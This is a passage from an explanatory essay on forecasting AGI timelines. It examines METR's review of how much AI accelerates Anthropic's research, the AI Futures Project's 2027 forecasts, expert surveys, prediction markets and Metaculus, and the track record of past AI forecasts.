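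Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That motive is reasonable, but without the evidence, the 80% figure on which later forecasts rely is a guess by a few people that nobody else can check.

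Anthropic's public statements may have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

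Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole programme. McCandlish had also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but the company does not seem to have published it by the end of November.

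### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows step by step that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and only the software part sped up. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the labour gain is the square of the software gain. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she takes a software gain of 2x to 3x and gets a labour gain of 4x to 9x. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure for today to about 10x,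 which is close to the 12x in the Slack polls.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the polls are weak evidence and the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation requires labour to be two to three times as productive.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later began to doubt them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two estimates of the labour gain. The middle column of the table below uses the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's model, and the last column gives Tadepalli's results.

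| Gain in labour | Gain in software progress, before easy ideas run out | Gain in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7x | 2.9x | about 1.6x |
| 1.3x | 1.16x | about 1.1x |

The overall gain is smaller than the software gain because training compute contributes to progress whether or not AI helps the researchers. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, a 1.16x software gain becomes a 1.1x overall gain. The same calculation would turn 2.9x into 2.3x, so Tadepalli's 1.6x presumably also allows for easy ideas being used up.

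He considers 7x absurd because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the compute it uses for experiments, than its best models. The headcount figure is so high because adding people helps less than making each person faster. He calculates that a team would need 49 times as many people to match one whose members all work seven times as fast.

The 1.3x comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier AI. Their median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply labour gains of 1.29x and 1.34x.

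OpenAI's question seems better than a Slack poll because people have to think about what they would give up. But it compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. The 1.3x figure therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, and it describes a different company. Tadepalli expects the true overall gain from AI labour to be slightly above 1.1x. The evidence fits any labour gain from somewhat above 1.3x to about 10x, a range too wide to confirm or refute METR's 80%.

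### The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure follows if the pace has risen by 90% and AI causes 80% of the rise. The estimate surprised them because, less than three months earlier, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group.

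They then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | during 2027 |
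| AI Futures Model, limited to runs that match METR | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method assumes that AI keeps acquiring it at the recent, faster rate, and so suggests that this rate alone is enough for SAR to arrive in 2027. The second method gives the latest date but relies on self-reports, which the group admits may be too high. None of the three methods includes any further speed-up from automation.

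The fourth method is based on the observation that each extra point on the capability index now adds more to research than it used to. It gives December 2027 if the self-reported labour gains are accurate, and July if automation made no real difference until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software progress can sustain an explosion by itself, which is the question about r.

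For the last method, the group ran its full model with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x in November 2026. Half of these runs reach SAR by February 2027. The group also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, which moved the dates later because it implied slower growth.

February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. Under the model that produced it, the observed speed-up had a chance of less than 4%, so the model's structure may be wrong, and filtering its runs can't fix that. In the typical run that remains after filtering, AI also chooses experiments as well as the median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the small gains AI models had made in METR's NanoGPT speedrun. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

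The methods also share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic's staff or models supplied. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x implies an AI contribution of 1.2x to 2.6x. A forecast based on 1.2x would look much more like the group's August forecasts.

All the group's forecasters nevertheless judged SAR likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

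That assumption became somewhat less certain on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The article objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. Even if the delay is real, six weeks at one company would change the forecast little, and researchers can keep using the previous model during each 14-day wait. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which could matter much more if new models arrive every few months.

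### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in the compute used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly raised it, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In his follow-up of 28 November, Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

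He infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. METR considered experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and may have seen figures that would settle the matter, but the redactions make it impossible to tell. How much of the acceleration is attributed to each cause also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

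A forecast depends more on which causes can continue. AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but a company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until there are none left to move. After that, its experimental compute can grow no faster than its total supply. If Tadepalli is right, the limits on chips and power also apply to the feedback loop.

Google's recovery is another reason for doubt. Many people expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pull ahead of Google because they had better internal models to do their research, and Tadepalli had written Google off. Google's newest Gemini models have done very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. But if AI labour were already the main driver of progress, a company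 with weaker AI should have found it hard to catch up.

Davidson observes that progress did become faster, which sceptics need to explain. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should conclude that research effort yields more progress than people thought, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew unusually fast. Higher returns to effort would themselves make an explosion more likely. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap the pace at several times today's.

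### From automated research to AGI

METR's evidence concerns AI research, and Tadepalli argues that it has no bearing on how quickly a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would lead to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). Many people who expect AGI late accept that AI will automate AI research. They think the next step will be slow because developers must collect data about other kinds of work, which a faster algorithm can't supply. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more research milestone, so in the model, speeding up research automatically brings TED-AI closer.

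AECI also does not measure success at poorly defined work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his much lower estimates of real-world ability mainly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable data. Anthropic's models may therefore have improved twice as fast on checkable tasks but much less than that on the work that separates a SAR from AGI.

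The feedback loop's effect on a date depends on how far away the milestone is. The table gives that distance in years of progress at the 2024–25 pace. The third column assumes a constant pace of twice that. The last two columns assume that the pace starts at twice the 2024–25 level and doubles every year, either without limit or up to four times the 2024–25 level.

| Progress still needed, in years at the old pace | Old pace | Steady 2x | Doubling yearly | Doubling yearly, up to 4x |
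|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 30 | 30 years | 15 years | 3.5 years | 7.8 years |

If a SAR was two years away at the old pace, it is now about a year away whether or not progress keeps accelerating, so that date depends mainly on whether METR's 2x speedup is real. If AGI was 30 years away at the old pace, the same speedup brings it only to 15 years. The date then depends mostly on whether the loop keeps accelerating and whether research done by AI can replace experience of the rest of the world's work.

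## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets say

Any model of the feedback loop depends on someone's judgement of its uncertain inputs, and many published AGI dates come from judgement alone. Several organisations collect such judgements from AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of prediction websites. The median dates from their latest rounds vary from 2028 to 2098, largely because the questions describe different events.

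### How many opinions become one date

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks some of them for the chance of an event by three set years, and others for the years in which they think its chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The group fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

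Both steps affect the result. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 30% within 50. A gamma curve through those points reaches 50% after more than 80 years, although she gave no estimate beyond 50. Now suppose three researchers give chances of 90%, 40% and 20% by 2047. Their average is 50%, so the survey's median is 2047, even though two of the three think the event will probably come later. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median answer. Here that is 40%, so the same opinions would put the 50% date after 2047.

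AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a median year by itself. It suggests giving two probabilities, a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those dates are 55 years apart and still leave a 40% chance that the true date falls outside that range.

Metaculus members enter a probability curve over dates and can change it at any time. The site combines the curves and gives recent forecasts more weight, because many members never update their old ones.

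People usually read a prediction market's price as a probability, so if a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2036 costs 60 cents, they take the chance to be 60%. But a trader has to wait ten years for her money, which might earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate, buying the share is worthwhile only if she puts the chance above 89%, and betting against AGI at 40 cents is worthwhile only if she puts it below 41%. Anyone in between has no reason to trade, so the price could stay at 60 cents even if opinion changed a great deal. Manifold's AGI market uses play money, which removes most of the cost of waiting but also most of the financial penalty for being wrong.

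### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The questions have hardly changed. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and about 700 replied. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six conferences and journals, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers.

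The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey round | Median for every task | Years ahead | Median for every occupation |
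|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The "every task" column gives the date for what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. That date changed most between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The wider sample may also have contributed to the change. The combined 2023 forecast still gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

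Expert forecasts have not always moved towards earlier dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–13 survey in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. That range is earlier than the 2016 result and close to the one from December 2024. The 2012–13 and 2016 results most likely differ because the surveys had different respondents and used the same phrase for different things.

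Only about one in ten of those invited answered the latest AI Impacts survey. Its organisers think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals it draws on. Those staff may well expect AGI sooner. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

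A newer but much smaller poll gives earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median respondent expects it between 2029 and 2031. With so few people, chance alone could move any of these percentages by up to ten points.

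In the same poll, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. They could be almost entirely different people from the 47% who said AGI existed or was at most two years away, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Why "every task" comes decades before "every occupation"

In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date for automating every occupation is 56 years later than the median date for automating every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the group puts one question to some participants and the other to the rest, so the gap doesn't require any individual to have given contradictory answers. But both sets of participants come from the same pool of researchers, so a gap this large must come mostly from the questions. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording of a question changes people's answers.

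Slow adoption cannot explain much of the 56-year gap. AI Impacts asks when automation will become feasible, not when employers will carry it out, although some respondents may have confused the two. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. On that estimate, confusing feasibility with adoption would add roughly a decade.

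Another result from 2023 suggests that people forecast more cautiously when they picture a particular job. 80,000 Hours notes that respondents gave a 25% chance of AI doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's job, so the chance for that job should be at least as high. Perhaps respondents think of the awkward parts of their own work when asked about AI researchers, but guess about intelligence in general when asked about every task.

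If so, the later dates deserve more weight than they usually get, since people who picture the details of a job have considered what the machine must do. But they may also overestimate the difficulty of their own profession. The survey can't show whether that error is larger than the error of overlooking the details, and anyone who quotes 2042 without 2098 is assuming that it is.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

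The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the spring 2026 survey, both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The experts' date is eight years later than the one AI Impacts got in December 2024, even though the institute's definition is in most ways easier to meet and its experts had seen another 16 months of rapid progress. The definition leaves out physical work and allows some failures and a higher cost. The gap may be partly because the institute takes the median answer and asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The rest is probably disagreement between the two sets of experts.

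The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which leaves much less room for argument about definitions. The best model's horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach eight hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the general public. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in only about ten months. The typical expert must have expected the trend to slow sharply, which helps to explain the late date for AGI.

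On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank in importance with agriculture or the rise of humans, while their chance of AGI by 2039 works out at about 20%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. Still, many panellists seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

### Metaculus and smaller groups of forecasters

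In 2020, Metaculus members put the first general AI system about 50 years away. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before, although AI had kept improving. On 26 July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was October 2032 for that system (about 1,900 forecasters) and 23 August 2028 for a less demanding "weakly general" system (about 1,800).

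Other forecasters have used the same definition of a general system. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members also know more about AI and are more interested in it than the 2022 group. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from who was forecasting.

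All these figures predate METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The AI Futures Project responded to the report within days, but its forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said at the end of 2025 that his forecast was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The project now considers a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. One new measurement can also change its model's forecast substantially. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI chooses experiments, reports that adding its result to the model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

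On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Such a headline gives the earliest date that some people take seriously, so it can be accurate even if most experts expect superintelligence much later.

### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. 80,000 Hours has collected their statements:

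- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 and "probably 3–5 years away" in January 2025, which means 2028 to 2030. In June 2026 he said AGI was only a few years out.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that powerful capabilities were two to three years away. A year later he said that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, if the exponential trend continued.
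- Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By July 2026 he was saying, "We are, like, in the singularity now."

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build. They also raise money by persuading investors that the technology will soon be enormously valuable, and few people would run such a company if they thought AGI was a century away. Leaders who want regulation have a further reason to stress how little time is left. These are reasons to discount their dates, but not to ignore them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic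 over the previous 18 months.

A bigger problem is that most of the statements are too vague to check. It is unclear, for example, what would show that Altman was wrong about the singularity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast in May 2026 that is easier to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes him as giving a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be powerful enough to "autonomously build its own successor". People could still disagree about what counts as autonomous.

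### How much of the spread is real disagreement

The table gives the latest medians from each source, with the AI Futures Project's November forecast for comparison. The two most common causes of confusion are in the third and fifth columns.

| Source | Date asked | Definition | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
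| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
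| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | Four tests, including a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | Four tests, including robotic manipulation | October 2032 | None |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | None |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None |
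| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI matches top experts at almost all mental work | Around the end of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The medians span 70 years, excluding the AI Futures forecast, which is for a different milestone and assumes no slowdown. Comparing pairs of forecasts that differ in only one respect is a fair way to estimate how much each difference contributes to that range.

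Definitions have the largest effect on forecast dates. AI Impacts put its two questions to the same kind of researcher in the same month, and the median answers are 56 years apart. That gap was 69 years in 2023, so it may have narrowed further by now. Forecasts under the two Metaculus definitions differ by only about four years.

The age of a forecast matters less, at least for the "every task" question. The median answer moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and December 2024, including five years in the last 14 months of that period. If it has kept moving at a rate between the long-run average and that recent pace, the median would now be between 2034 and 2038, so the old answers are perhaps four to eight years too late. They distort the occupations date more, since it moved 18 years earlier between the last two rounds.

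Comparing Alexander's forecast with that of the institute's experts helps isolate disagreement, because both date from 2026 and use similar definitions, though his is somewhat easier to meet. His median is 2034, and theirs is about 2057 without the condition that AGI arrives this century. If the easier definition accounts for a few years of the 23-year gap, 15 to 20 years of disagreement remain.

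Very roughly, definitions account for about 40 of the 70 years, the age of the answers for 5 to 10, and real disagreement for 15 to 20. These parts overlap, and a different choice of pairs would change them. For someone who only wants to know when AI will be able to do most cognitive work, the occupations question can be left out, and most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

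Better definitions would not remove the disagreement. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof reported in November holds up, the answer may have come about 14 years before the deadline.

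## How much confidence a date deserves

The best reason to trust a forecaster is a record of similar forecasts that came true. Nobody has one for AGI, so readers have to judge from old predictions whose dates have passed and from newer ones about smaller steps, such as benchmark scores.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dates that people had given since 1950 for AI with human-level abilities. The dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Another is that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of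 the 55 predictions that could be tested for this gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The paper also reported that experts' predicted dates looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to mark experts apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% from futurists and 27% from other AI researchers. The groups are small, but they differ, and the tendency to predict AI in a couple of decades mostly remains after the correction.

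A forecast that stays the same number of years away isn't always mistaken. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median date 20 years away. But this assumes that decades of AI research provide no information about how close AGI is. Many current forecasts don't fit this pattern. In July 2026, for example, Metaculus members expected the first general AI system in about six years.

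Armstrong and Sotala also explain why we should expect experts to be bad at forecasting AGI. People develop good judgement when they repeat a task and soon find out how they did, and forecasting AGI offers neither.

### Forecasts of smaller steps

Forecasts about benchmarks do get checked against results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the results of the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

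| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models contributed to all four of these results, so each group came closer to making one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The tournament's median forecasts were far more accurate than individual ones, but even they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Participants in a Metaculus tournament with financial rewards also underestimated progress on benchmarks,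 according to results published by Open Philanthropy.

By 2025, at least one group of forecasters had caught up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (forecast 62%, actual 82%) and too high on a coding one (forecast 88%, actual 81%). They made their largest error on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30 billion.

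In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and he suggests that what they expect within six months tends to take six to 18 months. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

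Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

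These scores cover one short period in which AI advanced unusually fast. Anyone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well in that period, so the scores are weak evidence that company leaders have better judgement than everyone else.

### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

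Kokotajlo's record was one reason people took the scenario seriously. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he described the next five years of AI and got most of it right, though he dated American limits on chip exports to China more than a year too late and expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. This favourable assessment comes from Scott Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027* as a volunteer. The record is also subject to selection, because many people write about the future of AI and readers remember the ones who turn out to be right.

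In February 2026 the scenario's authors graded it and found progress running at about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to the news site Observer. Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI was adding only 17% as much to research as they had predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends on that quantity. One of the authors replied that AI company revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

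The grade rose to between 70% and 90% in August. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the estimate had been 17% of the forecast. At least one of these estimates was probably poor, because the contribution would have had to grow extremely fast to change that much in nine months. The February estimate predates METR's access to Anthropic's internal data, and the November one depends on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

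A pace somewhat below 100% shouldn't count against the forecasters. They wrote the scenario around the most likely date, which comes before the median because AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates. They therefore thought events would probably run slower than the scenario.

### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle the date of AGI

A correct forecast favours one view of AGI over another only if the two views predicted different things. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected that later. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. He and Lifland disagree less about future benchmark scores than about whether high scores bring AI close to doing real work. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy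 on its short-run questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophes.

A forecaster can also get a trend right but misjudge which tasks it covers. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that it is about 20 times as long. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work is a third to half as long as on METR's. By these estimates, the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the randomly picked ones, which is nearly two years of progress if it doubles every four months.

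The record counts against people who expected the trend to stop, because AI scored higher than they predicted. It also gives good reason to expect scores to keep rising for another year or two, but it is much weaker evidence of how many jobs a system with those scores could do.

### How the choice of curve sets the date

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. One of its main criticisms was that the model behind *AI 2027* used, without good justification, a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

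A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

months = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 | 15 years | 4.8 years |

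The accelerating curve reaches any number of doublings within five years. If AI's present time horizon were a thousand times shorter, it would need ten more doublings, which would add five years on the steady curve. On the accelerating curve, going from 20 doublings to 30 adds less than five months. Anyone who assumes such a curve will therefore get an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today. The curve could still be right if longer tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't, but then the forecast is based mostly on that argument and very little on the data.

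AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the model had important limitations and a few errors, but rejects most of the criticism. The group corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait counted from April 2025. The group argues that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course.

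That is a reasonable defence of building models, but it doesn't defend the original date. A correction of more than two years also shows that the first version understated its uncertainty. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, reports trying out the code with the probability of the accelerating curve set to about zero, out of distrust for that curve.

### Obstacles, shared evidence and late updates

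A model can include only the obstacles that modelers have thought of. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Forecasters apparently overlook obstacles more easily when a technology needs new equipment at an affordable price.

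The obstacle that AI forecasts are most likely to miss is the need for an idea nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well but have no good way to forecast insight. People who forecast AGI from compute or time horizons treat it as grind. If AGI also needs a new idea, such as a way for models to learn on the job, their forecasts are too early by an unknown amount. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as their example of an insight nobody could date. Claude has now reportedly helped to find such a proof, so AI might also supply whatever idea AGI still needs.

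Agreement between forecasters is worth less if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose n forecasters tend to make errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

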